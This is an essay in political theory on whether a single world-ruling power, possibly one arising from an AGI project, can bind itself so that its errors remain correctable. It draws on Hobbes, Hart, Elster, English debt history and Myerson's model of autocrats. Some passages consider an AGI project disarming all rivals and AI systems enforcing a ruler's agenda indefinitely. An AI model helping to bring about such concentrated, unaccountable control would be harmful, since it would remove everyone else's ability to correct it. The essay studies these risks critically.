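# Can a Single Controlling Power Deliberately Keep Its Own Mistakes Correctable?

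## One ruling power, its mistakes, and the proposal that it bind itself

Self-binding means acting now to make some of one's own later choices impossible, harder, or subject to someone else's consent. A gambler who asks a casino to refuse him entry for a year has bound himself. Several writers on the long-term future have suggested that a ruler with decisive power over the whole world, and no rival left to check it, could do something similar. Such a ruler could fix one course permanently, or it could bind itself so that people can still find and correct its mistakes.

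A concentrated controller is a person, small group or institution that no outside power can remove or overrule. An absolute monarch comes close within one country, though a neighbouring army can still depose him. Nobody has ever held that kind of power over the whole world.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enough people followed and enforced on one another. Bostrom stressed that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain many people with different goals, and its inhabitants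 or their elected representatives could decide what it does. In such a world republic, no outside body could overrule the government, but voters could still dismiss it. The definition therefore leaves open whether anyone inside a singleton can correct its errors.

Bostrom also gave reasons to want a singleton. It could stop arms races or a wasteful scramble for the resources of space, which separate powers might be unable to stop by agreement. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one.

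More recent writers see artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, as a possible route to a single ruling power. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), a working note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes how this might happen. The first project to build AGI would have to choose whom or what the system obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, the project could gain enough of a lead to disarm every other military power and keep competitors from catching up. It would hand power back only if it chose to. MacAskill and Hadshar do not predict this outcome. It depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the progress is, which they say nobody yet knows.

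### Four steps in correcting an error

To correct a mistake, people have to notice it, be able to argue against it, decide to change course, and carry out the change. A ruler can let others notice and argue while keeping firm control of the decision and how it is carried out.

Immanuel Kant described and admired such a ruler in his 1784 essay *What is Enlightenment?* Only one prince in the world, Frederick II of Prussia, tells his subjects, "Argue as much as you will, and about what you will, but obey!" On Kant's account, a taxpayer who finds a levy unjust may publish his reasons as a scholar, for anyone to read and answer. He must still pay, and the authorities may punish him if he complains impudently when the bill comes. The king still decides whether to repeal the levy or stop collecting it, so the levy stays if the taxpayer's argument doesn't persuade him, however good it is.

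Kant wrote that only a ruler like Frederick, with a large and disciplined army, could allow so much argument, and that a republic would not dare to. He hoped that free thinking would slowly change the character of the people and eventually the principles of government, but nothing in the arrangement obliged the king to let that happen.

Karl Popper built a theory of democracy around the steps that Frederick kept for himself. In *From the archives*, an essay for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) complained that political theorists since Plato had asked who should rule. He wanted to ask instead how to constitute a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. His answer was to let a majority vote dismiss the government. He thought that any ruler may be wrong, that a constitution which prevents mistakes is hard if not impossible to write, and that "this very imperfect procedure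 is the best so far invented," though he did not think that majorities are usually right.

A concentrated controller that nobody inside can dismiss fails Popper's test. The self-binding proposal is meant to get the main benefit of dismissal, the repair of errors, from a ruler who cannot lose office. Even if it succeeded completely, it would not answer Popper's objection that a dictator, however benevolent, robs everyone else of their responsibility.

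### What it means for the future to be locked in

Self-binding is meant to prevent what writers on the long-term future call lock-in. They disagree about how to define the term, and the definition affects what a self-binding ruler would have to achieve.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023), defines an important feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and a much smaller set of possibilities has any non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. Human extinction is a lock-in event on this definition. Lock-in also occurs if many independent groups leave for space in different directions and this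 makes global coordination permanently infeasible.

The three authors worry most about global value lock-in, in which the many different values that powerful actors might come to hold narrow to a much smaller range. All powerful actors then hold values from that range, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. Lock-in can count even if it lasts only millions of years rather than forever, provided that it makes a large difference to how good the long-run future is.

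Toby Ord defines lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change" (quoted in *AGI and Lock-in*). In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". According to a survey of definitions by Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, Ord also divides unrecoverable dystopias into three kinds. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone wants the world as it is, but people cannot coordinate to change it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its wishes on the rest. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have but are mistaken about its worth.

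Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman decline to use Ord's definition because it requires a list of who has which options. That list is hard to draw up when a civilisation contains beings designed to dislike certain changes, because it is unclear whether a being can change course if it is physically able to but will never want to. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) makes a similar point about rulers, who might shape society in one way forever even though they could change their minds on any given day. A definition of lock-in based on impossibility excludes this case, which is one of the central cases it ought to cover. The essay prefers the definition based on uncertainty, but grants that no sharp line separates lock-in from milder ways the past shapes the future.

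The definition based on uncertainty has its own drawback, which the paper proposing it acknowledges. It does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one individual's current best guess about society from the settled views of a society that has reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind, but remains open to doing so.

Suppose a ruler decrees a doctrine after an afternoon's thought and builds machinery that gives it a 99% chance of lasting a million years. Another society has argued over its principles for centuries and also has a 99% chance of keeping them that long. The definition treats the two alike, but only the society would change its principles if someone presented a new and decisive argument against them. A ruler that binds itself must also leave its doctrine open to change by such an argument, and a low probability of change doesn't show whether it has done so.

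*AGI and Lock-in* offers a way to describe the goal. An institution can be stable against some influences and open to others, and the paper says it is plausibly good for one to resist every influence except "a few endorsed sources of change", such as votes in a democracy or reflection on moral questions. It also warns that building such an institution might require some of the same procedures as locking in a specific set of values. A ruler able to guarantee an open future could therefore probably also lock in values of its choosing.

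Formation Research makes a simpler proposal, to lock in the value of never banning criticism. It argues that if people can criticise anything, there is always room to overhaul a stable regime. Kant's Prussia is a counterexample. Its scholars could criticise the laws in print and the regime could carry on regardless, because freedom to criticise ensures that people can notice and contest mistakes but does not ensure that the regime corrects them.

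### Why a single ruler is a one-shot gamble

The world has survived terrible mistakes by individual states, and Bostrom's explanation is that other states limit the damage. If one country adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors overtake it and may intervene or invade. Some of its people emigrate, technology and science arrive from abroad, and the example of better-run societies encourages reform or revolution. He argues that none of these checks would operate in a bad singleton.

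History gives the point some support. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and ended because Germany lost a war, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would face neither foreign armies nor comparison with richer countries. Death has also limited bad rulers, but AI systems that carry out a ruler's aims need not age or die. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that a dominant institution built on AGI could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. Their claim is about feasibility, and they say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it.

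Choosing such a ruler is a gamble the world takes only once, and the ruler's mistakes may last as long as civilisation does. An electorate also gambles when it picks a president, but it can replace a bad one at the next election.

MacAskill and Hadshar use a deliberately simple calculation to illustrate the danger of depending on one leader. They assume that the leader of a democratic country has a 20% chance of harbouring authoritarian impulses. If that leader alone controls the first AGI project, there is a 20% chance of an attempt to establish an autocracy. If the leaders of four countries would all have to collude, the chance is 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16%. The multiplication is valid only if the four leaders turn authoritarian independently, which they would not if the same political mood swept several countries at once.

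Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers a hopeful side of the same problem, the chance that someone in power is strongly motivated to pursue the correct values, whatever those turn out to be. In its model, such people are rare, so when there are few powerholders, each additional one raises the chance that such a person has a say. At an assumed rate of one in 10,000, a single ruler drawn at random has a 0.01% chance of being such a person, whereas a group of 10,000 powerholders has about a 63% chance of including at least one. Once there are enough powerholders for such people to be present, adding more reduces the spread of outcomes without changing the average.

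Adding powerholders can also do harm. If one person acting alone could wreck the future, each addition raises the odds of including someone who would, although Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that any individual could do so much damage. The figures also assume that powerholders differ from each other as much as two people picked at random, and a group that seizes power together would probably be far more alike. Forethought adds that a lone dictator, surrounded by yes-men who depend on him, may never hear a forceful case for values other than his own, so he is less likely to notice the errors he started with.

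### The proposal and its argument

Self-binding is supposed to let people repair the result if this gamble goes wrong. The ruler would bind itself to keep the means of correction in place, without binding itself to any particular answer. This follows a distinction Kant drew when he considered a body of clergymen who swear to uphold an unchangeable creed. He argued that their contract is void, even if parliaments and peace treaties confirm it, because no age may put the next in a position where it cannot rid itself of errors. He allowed such a compact for a short and definite time, provided that everyone could publish criticism of it meanwhile.

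Its advocates have four devices in mind. Internal pluralism is lasting disagreement inside the ruling power among people or bodies with some independent standing, such as the "internal ecology" of different societies that Bostrom thought a good singleton might maintain. Deliberation means thinking for a long time before taking irreversible steps. Its most ambitious version is the long reflection, a period in which a secure civilisation works out what it wants to do with its future. A sunset clause ends a power or a law on a set date unless someone renews it, and MacAskill and Hadshar recommend such a time limit for whatever arrangement first governs an AGI project. A reversible decision is one that somebody able and willing can later undo without too much loss or effort. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* favours delaying steps that are hard to reverse, such as widespread space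 settlement.

The case for relying on these devices can be set out as an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. A supreme power can bind itself.
2. Something would enforce the binding.
3. The binding would outlast changes in the ruler's values.
4. What the binding preserves would find and repair the errors that matter.
5. Therefore the gamble on a single ruler becomes correctable.

A supreme power may not be able to bind itself, since whoever has the authority to make a rule would seem to have the authority to repeal it. Even a valid rule constrains the controller only if someone can enforce it, and in that case power is no longer wholly concentrated. One suggested solution is a constitution that AGI systems enforce.

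The third premise is that rulers change over time. They age, change their minds and hand over to successors, and some of these changes are value drift, meaning changes of aim that the earlier ruler did not choose and would not endorse. A binding has to hold against drift but allow changes that come from learning, or it would preserve the errors it exists to expose. Drift and learning can be indistinguishable to an outsider. When a ruler in its fiftieth year repeals a rule from its first, it may have become corrupt or wiser.

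Safeguards that survive intact may still miss the worst mistakes, which is why the argument needs its fourth premise. *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that a ruler with advanced technology could design later generations to endorse the regime, and so would not need to suppress dissent. This would be Ord's desired dystopia. Councils could still meet and laws could still come up for renewal on schedule, but nobody taking part would see anything to object to.

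The conclusion needs all four premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. Even if they are all true, it follows only that the gamble is correctable, meaning that a bad start need not last forever. That alone does not make a single ruler a better bet than several.

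## Whether a power with no superior can be bound by its own rules

A ruler with no rival anywhere might promise never to close the newspapers, which help people notice and argue about the ruler's mistakes. If the papers report ten years later that the ruler's largest irrigation scheme is failing, the ruler may want to shut them down. Writers on sovereignty have disagreed since the sixteenth century about whether such a promise constrains the ruler at all.

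### Bodin and Hobbes: nobody can bind himself

Jean Bodin, in *The six books of a common-weale*, which first appeared in French in 1576, defined sovereignty as the highest, absolute and perpetual power over the citizens of a state. This excluded anyone who held power on loan, such as a Roman dictator, who had enormous authority but gave it up when his commission ended. A true sovereign makes and repeals laws for everyone without needing anyone's consent. Bodin concluded that such a ruler cannot bind himself even if he wants to, because nobody can impose a law on himself about something that depends only on his own will. He pointed out that French royal edicts ended with the words "for such is our good pleasure".

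Bodin still held that the laws of God and nature bind every prince, and he took them to forbid a king to seize property without just cause or levy taxes at will. A king also may not change the fundamental laws attached to the crown, such as the Salic law that kept women from the French throne, and his successor can annul anything he does against them.

Bodin also distinguished laws from covenants. A prince who swears to keep one of his own laws may drop it without his subjects' consent once it stops serving justice. A covenant between prince and subjects binds both sides, and neither may break it to the other's harm without the other's consent. On this view, the ruler should sign a contract with the newspaper publishers as well as issue a decree. Breaking the contract would be wrong, but the publishers could not appeal to a higher court, because Bodin's sovereign answers only to God.

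Thomas Hobbes rejected the exception for covenants. In Part II of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that only the sovereign can make or repeal laws, so it can free itself from any law whenever it likes, and someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. Therefore "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". He had already dealt with promises to subjects in *De Cive* (1642), where he argued that the sovereign's will includes the will of every citizen, so the sovereign can release itself from a promise on the citizen's behalf. By that argument, the publishers' contract is no more binding than the decree.

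Hobbes's sovereign also appoints everyone who interprets the law, since otherwise "the Interpreter becomes the Legislator". A ruler who had promised never to close a newspaper could appoint judges who rule that a paper criticising the irrigation scheme is a seditious pamphlet, or that sealing its presses for a safety inspection does not count as closing it. In *Leviathan* the sovereign is still God's subject and must obey the laws of nature, but no citizen can hold it to them.

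Hobbes's argument is weak where it moves from "can be free whenever he likes" to "is free already", because it assumes that release is immediate. Suppose a ruler has made a rule against censoring the press, and a repeal takes effect only a year after the ruler announces it. The ruler can still free itself eventually, but it must wait a year before it can censor. Hobbes would answer that the ruler can abolish the waiting period too, and do so at once. That depends on whether a lawmaker can protect a rule against its own later decisions.

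### Hart: two kinds of unlimited power

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that Hobbes had misunderstood what a legal limit is. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagined a king called Rex. Everyone in his country accepts that Rex's orders are law unless they imprison someone without trial. If Rex issues such an order, it is invalid, like a will signed without witnesses, and the courts ignore it. Rex has not disobeyed anyone or broken a duty. Hart called this kind of limit a legal disability. It doesn't require a superior whom Rex obeys, so Hobbes was wrong to claim that whoever limits a power must hold a greater one.

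Rex's disability comes from a rule that other people accept. In another chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart asked whether a supreme legislature can create one for itself, and found that "unlimited power" has two meanings. A legislature with continuing power has the same full authority at every moment, so it can never reduce its successors' authority. One with self-embracing power can limit itself irrevocably, but it can use that power only once. Hart compared them to two ideas of an omnipotent God, one who always remains omnipotent and one who can destroy his own omnipotence. Which power a legislature has depends on the rule that judges and officials in fact accept, since logic favours neither.

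On the accepted view in Britain, Parliament has continuing power, meaning it can always repeal its own earlier laws. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 took the choice of election dates away from the prime minister and generally required two-thirds of the House of Commons to agree to an early election. In 2019 the government could not get that majority, so Parliament passed a short Act by simple majority to hold the election. Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in 2022.

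Even this rule is uncertain at its limits. In a 2005 case about the ban on fox hunting, some judges suggested in passing that Parliament's power may have limits. Hart held that the limits of Parliament's power depend on a social rule among officials. Adam Tucker builds on this view in *Uncertainty in the rule of recognition* and describes how such a rule can be indeterminate.

A singleton with continuing power could guarantee a free press only until it decided otherwise. It could not entrench its errors in law either, so it could repeal a bad law as soon as it recognised the mistake. A singleton with self-embracing power could permanently give up its power over the press, but it could also permanently protect a false creed in the same way.

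The ruler cannot choose between these just by issuing a decree. If every official treats the latest order as decisive, a later order can replace even a decree marked "irrevocable". Hart conceded that no rule can be guaranteed against people who repudiate it. He showed that a supreme lawmaker can have legal limits, but those limits last only as long as judges, police and soldiers keep respecting them.

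### Elster and Holmes: why a ruler might want ropes

Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to work out what counts as binding oneself. Bruno Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) restates the conditions. The agent must act now to remove some of the options it would otherwise have later. Binding itself must be easier than resisting the temptation later would be. The act must also set off some cause that works on the agent from outside, so a decision alone is not enough. A decree protecting newspapers therefore doesn't bind the power that issued it until other people, or some physical obstacle, give it effect.

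In a passage that Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Spinoza proposed that officials could hold a king to his own laws. He argued that a king's fundamental laws are his standing orders, so ministers who refuse a command that breaks those laws are obeying him completely, just as Ulysses' crew obeyed his earlier order when they refused to untie him from the mast. He cited the kings of Persia, who could not repeal an established law, according to Daniel 6.

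The biblical story shows how the practice can go wrong. Officials persuade King Darius to decree that, for thirty days, anyone who prays to anyone but him will be thrown to the lions. They then catch Daniel praying. Darius spends the rest of the day trying to save him, but the decree cannot be changed, and Daniel is thrown into the den, where only a miracle keeps him alive. The law bound the king just as Spinoza wanted, and it stopped him from correcting a mistake he already regretted.

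In 1979 Elster treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself. By 2000 he had partly withdrawn the idea, because the people who write constitutions mostly bind others, such as political opponents and later generations. A press law written by an absolute ruler would likewise restrain police chiefs, ministers and heirs. Hobbes could accept this, since a sovereign's laws bind its subordinates. The law might work well for a century without anyone testing it against the ruler who issued it. Long-lived constitutions are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that a supreme power can bind itself.

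In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the American political theorist Stephen Holmes replied to Rousseau's claim that it is absurd for a will to put itself in chains for the future. Holmes argued that limits can give a government abilities it would otherwise lack. For instance, according to Wikisum's notes on a later version of the essay, dividing powers makes clear who is responsible for what and lets officials specialise.

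A ruler that gives up the power to close newspapers, for example, gains knowledge that it could not get by command. Bodin observed that a prince depends on the eyes, ears and reports of others. Editors who fear closure will report that an irrigation scheme is going well even when its dam is leaking. If they know that they are safe, the ruler can read about the leak before the dam bursts.

This gives the ruler a good reason to want the limit, but only as long as it needs the information. That reason doesn't apply when newspapers expose the ruler's own crimes, because the ruler already knows about those. Holmes was also writing about democracies, where governments need their citizens' cooperation. A world ruler with machines to inspect its dams would need editors less.

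### Four things the promise might mean

"I will never close the newspapers" could describe any of four acts, and they differ in what happens when the ruler changes its mind.

The ruler might only be adopting a policy of restraint, resolving to leave the newspapers alone but changing nothing else. Hobbes described princes who hold back from using a right while giving up "nothing of their Right". Such a policy is still worth something. Verbeek, drawing on Michael Bratman's theory of planning, argues that making a plan gives a person a reason to stick to it, and that plans resist reconsideration unless new information turns up. But newspapers publish new information, and the ruler is most likely to reconsider its policy when a paper prints something unexpected and damaging, which is when the editors most need protection.

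The ruler could go further and remove some of its own options by dissolving the censor's office, burning the register of printers' addresses and giving every town its own press. These steps meet Elster's conditions because they make closing the papers harder. But a ruler that still commands the police can open a new office and send officers to find the printers. Shutting a newspaper takes only ordinary force, so the ruler cannot give up the option entirely without giving up most of its force.

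The ruler could instead delegate the matter to an independent court with orders to protect the newspapers, even from the ruler. Bodin regarded all delegated power as a loan, because a prince always keeps more power than he grants and can take back what he has granted. If the ruler can dismiss the judges, the court restrains it only for as long as it allows. If it can't, the judges hold some power of their own. The judges also face a problem that Krzysztof Pelc, in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, puts to his students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? The ruler will tell the judges that circumstances have changed since its original order, and sometimes it will be right.

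Abdication goes furthest, because the ruler gives its power away for good. Even the writers who denied that a sovereign can bind itself allowed for this. Bodin described how a people can give up its sovereignty by an unconditional gift, and Hobbes imagined a ruler who tires of the burden and plainly declares that he abandons his government. Hart considered an argument that Parliament could abolish itself and hand all its powers to the Manchester Corporation, the city's local government. After an abdication, the old ruler can no longer close the newspapers, but the new ruler can, and never promised not to. Dividing the power among several independent bodies would avoid this problem, but would leave no single ruler to bind.

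### The enforcement dilemma

A ruler with supreme power faces a dilemma in enforcing any rule it makes for itself. For example, it might make a rule against shutting newspapers. If nothing can stop the ruler from breaking that rule, the papers stay open only as long as the ruler wants them open. If a court, an army or a crowd can stop it, the ruler no longer has supreme power over newspapers.

Hobbes held in *Leviathan* that promises get their strength from fear of what will follow if one breaks them. A ruler without rivals has little to fear from breaking a promise. In *De Cive*, Hobbes argued that any limit on a power must come from a greater power. That greater power is either unlimited or limited by a still greater one, and the chain ends only with a power whose sole limit is the combined strength of its citizens.

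Constitutional lawyers face a similar regress. In *Parchment and Politics*, a *Harvard Law Review* article, Daryl Levinson asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound Ulysses to the mast. The usual answer is that institutions such as courts and the separation of powers hold politicians to the constitution. Levinson objects that this leaves the survival of those institutions unexplained, since they are open to attack too. Someone who explains a president's obedience by pointing to the courts still has to explain why the president leaves the courts alone.

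Levinson does not conclude that commitment is impossible, and the dilemma does not imply that it is. Someone can stop a ruler without being more powerful than the ruler, although Hobbes assumed otherwise. A bank clerk who holds one of the two keys to a vault can stop the manager from opening it, but cannot run the bank. Stopping someone requires only enough power over the act in question, so two bodies can each be able to stop the other without either being more powerful. Power can therefore be concentrated to different degrees, and more in some matters than in others. A ruler that wants its promise to bind has to give up some power, though perhaps much less than all of it.

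### Sharing power over one decision

Hart's discussion of Parliament contains a model for such a small sacrifice. Suppose that Parliament sets a minimum wage for engineers and provides that no later bill on engineers' pay will become law unless the Engineers' Union agrees. Changing that provision also requires the union's agreement. Hart thought that lawyers could make a respectable case for this arrangement even where Parliament has continuing power. Parliament would have changed who must take part in making law on engineers' pay, without putting any subject out of reach. In the same way, a world ruler could provide that no order to close a newspaper takes effect without the consent of an association of editors, and keep every other power.

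A determined government can get round this kind of protection, as South Africa's did in the 1950s. Under the country's founding Act of 1909, Parliament could remove the voting rights of Coloured men in the Cape only by a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. The government wanted to take these voters off the common roll but lacked the majority. When the courts rejected its attempt to proceed without one, the government enlarged the Senate, filled the new seats with supporters and got its two-thirds in 1956.

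The world ruler could likewise enrol ten thousand policemen in the association of editors. To prevent this, the association would have to control its own membership and have an income the ruler cannot cut off. The police would also have to refuse any closure order that lacked the association's consent. Each requirement takes more power from the ruler, who therefore gives up more than a single veto. This may be easier for a ruling group whose members already command separate forces, as the service chiefs in Chile's junta did.

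Hobbes, who was defending absolute monarchy, warned that anyone strong enough to protect everybody is also strong enough to oppress everybody. His warning also applies to an army that defends the newspapers against the ruler, since it could close them itself or demand payment for leaving them open. Giving editors only a veto is safer, because they cannot use it to shut anything down. They can still block a good reform, such as fixing a fault in the press law that profits them.

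### Barriers that need no guard

Some obstacles work without anyone to enforce them. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) lists several ways people restrict their own choices. They remove options, make them more expensive, delay them, or avoid learning that they exist.

Julius Caesar used ignorance to restrain himself after winning the Roman civil war. According to Seneca, he found letters to his defeated enemy Pompey from men who had opposed Caesar or stayed neutral, and he burned them because he preferred to avoid even the possibility of anger. No later order could bring the letters back. A ruler could similarly protect journalists by letting them publish unsigned articles and never collecting their names.

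Caesar's method works when an act depends on one thing that the ruler can destroy or choose not to acquire. A ruler who doesn't know who wrote an article can't punish its author, but can still seize the presses and close the newspaper.

Delay may work better for a promise of this kind. Suppose the ruler distributes millions of printing presses so widely that collecting them all would take ten years. This answers Hobbes's objection to a legal waiting period, which is that the ruler can quickly repeal it, because repealing a law would not make the presses any faster to collect. A ruler acting in a rage might calm down in that time, and people could argue with it. But a patient ruler would start collecting, and one with the resources of the whole world might finish in much less than ten years.

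A stronger barrier is also harder to correct. If nobody can remove the barrier, a ruler that discovers it has protected the wrong thing is in Darius's position. This matters less for a simple promise to leave newspapers open than for a detailed code of laws, which is likely to contain more mistakes.

Passive barriers also wear out, and a ruler can study them until it learns how to get past them. A barrier that could repair itself and adapt to new attacks would last longer, but it would have to recognise an attack and decide how to respond. A machine like that might amount to a second power, even if the ruler had built it.

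## Why anyone would believe the promise of a ruler without rivals

A promise is credible if other people have reason to believe it, either because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest later or because something will prevent the promiser from breaking it. Sincerity alone is not enough. A ruler may intend to leave the newspapers alone, but editors who doubt this will hold back bad news. A promise meant to bring mistakes to light therefore works only if people believe it in advance.

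Economists call a promise of this kind a credible commitment. Royal borrowing is useful for studying such commitments because lenders who doubt a king's word charge more interest or refuse to lend.

### How the English Crown became a good debtor

A ruler can try to earn trust by building a record of keeping its word, or it can submit to rules that prevent it from breaking its word. Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that rulers had very rarely earned trust by their record alone. A good record helps a king borrow again later, but a king who may lose his throne in this year's war cares much less about later, so he defaults. Kings also defaulted when they found someone else to borrow from. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale.

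The Stuart kings of the seventeenth century were bad debtors. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year was up, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. In the following years he demanded further renewals and paid no interest. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and did not repay the money until 1628. Creditors could expect little help from the courts, since the Stuarts dismissed chief justices who ruled against them. In 1672 the Crown stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

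In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II and took away the Crown's power to break its agreements on its own. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and he needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament represented people with wealth, including the Crown's creditors. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, made default harder still, because it handled the government's loans and would have had to stop payment itself if the government had stopped paying it interest. The Crown also knew that Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings.

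North and Weingast measured the effect in the government's debts, which grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% on its first large long-term loans in 1693 and 1694, but only 3% by 1731. Borrowers who want much more money usually have to pay higher interest, so the falling rate suggests that lenders had come to see the government as a safer risk.

Historians have disputed how much of this was due to the Revolution. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, lists several scholars who found no sharp change in interest rates or in the protection of property around 1688. Others argue that the important reforms of taxation and administration had built up slowly since the Civil War of the 1640s. The interest rates in North and Weingast are consistent with this criticism, since the government was still paying 8% in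 1698 and 5% in 1721. Sussman, in *Financial Developments in London*, suggests that the cost of capital fell partly because of more modest changes in the city's financial markets that preceded those of the eighteenth century.

Cox defends a narrower version of the original claim. He thinks people had mainly doubted whether the Stuarts would respect Parliament's rights, and that Parliament solved this problem by granting taxes for short periods. It gave William the customs revenue for six months, then for another six, then for a year. Cox calculated the share of each king's income that Parliament could cut off, giving less weight to money that Parliament had to wait longer to stop. For James II the share was about 7%. William's income was about £2.9 million a year, and Parliament could end about £2.2 million of it within a year, which comes to 69% after a 10% discount for the delay. Tax receipts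 had averaged £1.53 million before the Revolution. They had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700, as one would expect if Parliament had become more willing to trust the king with money, although the war with France also gave it a strong reason to pay.

On either account, people believed the Crown because somebody else could withhold what it needed. But North and Weingast write that the new institutions were "forced, often violently, upon the Crown", and that with a standing army the Crown might well have won. Parliament responded after the Revolution by making it illegal for the Crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, so that a king who planned to use force would have to break the law early, while his opponents still had time to organise.

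A ruler of the whole world would already have the army and would not need to borrow from anyone. England's history therefore shows how limits make a ruler's promises believable, but it gives such a ruler no reason to accept those limits.

### Why a leader might want a court that can depose him

The economist Roger Myerson described circumstances in which a leader would choose such limits. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), he imagined an island that yields an income R per year to whoever rules it. Challengers arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and the ruler must defeat each one in battle or lose everything. The ruler discounts future income at a rate δ. If δ is 0.05, he values income twenty years away at a little over a third of income today.

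Battles depend on captains, each of whom bears a cost c by fighting. A leader with n captains who faces a rival with m captains wins with probability

p = n^s / (n^s + m^s)

where s measures how much numbers matter. A leader with twice as many captains as his rival wins two times in three if s is 1, and four times in five if s is 2.

Captains fight only if they expect a reward afterwards. Myerson shows that each must receive an income of at least c(δ + λ)/p for as long as the leader stays in power. But the leader needs them on the day of the battle and has to pay them in the peaceful years that follow, when he could keep the money for himself.

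In Myerson's model, an absolute leader deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, that captain will not fight for him again, but the others never hear of it. The leader is then tempted to hire a large force and stop paying part of it. Captains can foresee this, so they do not believe his promise to keep a large force, and they have less reason to join because a smaller force is more likely to lose. Myerson proves that an absolute leader would always be better off if he could commit to more captains than he can credibly keep.

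A ruler can make his promises to his captains believable by bringing them together in a court, where they learn how he treats each of them. If he cheats one, they all stop trusting him. Myerson calls the court weak if its members can only abandon the ruler when the next challenger comes, and strong if their loss of confidence brings him down at once.

His numerical example uses R = 90, c = 5, δ = 0.05, λ = 0.2 and s = 1.5. When leaders can set up strong courts, competition drives each of them to recruit 30 captains and pay them 75 of the 90 units of revenue. This leaves the leader only 15 a year but gives him an even chance of winning a battle. A leader with a weak court cannot credibly recruit anybody against rivals with more than about 16 captains, and for an absolute leader the limit is about 12. Against rivals with 30 captains, either would fight alone and lose. A leader can therefore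 compete for the throne only if he gives his supporters the power to depose him.

### What happens when the challengers stop coming

A weak court is the more revealing case for a ruler without rivals, because its only weapon is the next challenger. Suppose the leader stops paying his captains. He keeps all the revenue until a challenger arrives, then loses for certain because nobody will fight for him. Allowing for the random wait and the discount rate, this is worth R/(δ + λ) to him. If he goes on paying n captains the lowest income they will accept, his position is worth

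v(n|m) = [R − nc(δ + λ)/p] / (δ + λ − λp)

He will keep his promise only if this is at least as good as cheating:

v(n|m) ≥ R/(δ + λ)

If both sides have equal forces, n equals m and p is one half, whatever the value of s. The condition becomes

[R − 2nc(δ + λ)] / (δ + λ/2) ≥ R/(δ + λ)

Multiplying both sides by the two denominators, which are positive, gives

R(δ + λ) − 2nc(δ + λ)² ≥ R(δ + λ/2)

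Subtracting R(δ + λ/2) from both sides leaves Rλ/2 on the left, less the captains' term, so

n ≤ Rλ / [4c(δ + λ)²]

With the values from Myerson's example, this limit is 18 divided by 1.25, or 14.4 captains. Cheating is worth 360 to the leader. Keeping his promise to ten captains is worth about 433, so he pays them. Keeping his promise to twenty is worth only about 267, so he would cheat them, and because they know this, they never join.

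The same formula shows what happens as challengers become rarer. The last column of the table gives the largest share of his revenue that the leader can credibly promise his captains, which is λ/[2(δ + λ)].

| Rate of challenges, λ | Average wait for a challenger | Most captains he can credibly keep | Largest share of revenue he can credibly promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 14.4 | 40% |
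| 0.05 | 20 years | 22.5 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 12.5 | 8.3% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 1.7 | 1.0% |
| 0 | never | 0 | 0% |

As λ falls, the number of captains rises at first, because each one needs less pay when he fights less often. The share of revenue that the ruler can credibly promise them keeps falling. This share doesn't depend on R or c, so a rich ruler can't credibly promise a larger share than a poor one. When λ reaches zero, the captains can't deter the ruler from cheating by threatening to stay at home next time, because there will be no more fights. He therefore gains by cheating them, whatever he has promised.

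Patience greatly changes the row for 1,000 years. A ruler that expected to live for a very long time might discount the future at only 0.0001 a year. It could then credibly promise about 45% of its revenue, even if it expected only one challenger in a thousand years. Such a ruler might therefore keep many promises out of prudence if it was not quite sure of its own safety. But no amount of patience helps when λ is exactly zero, and a ruler that can disarm everyone has good reason to push λ as low as it can.

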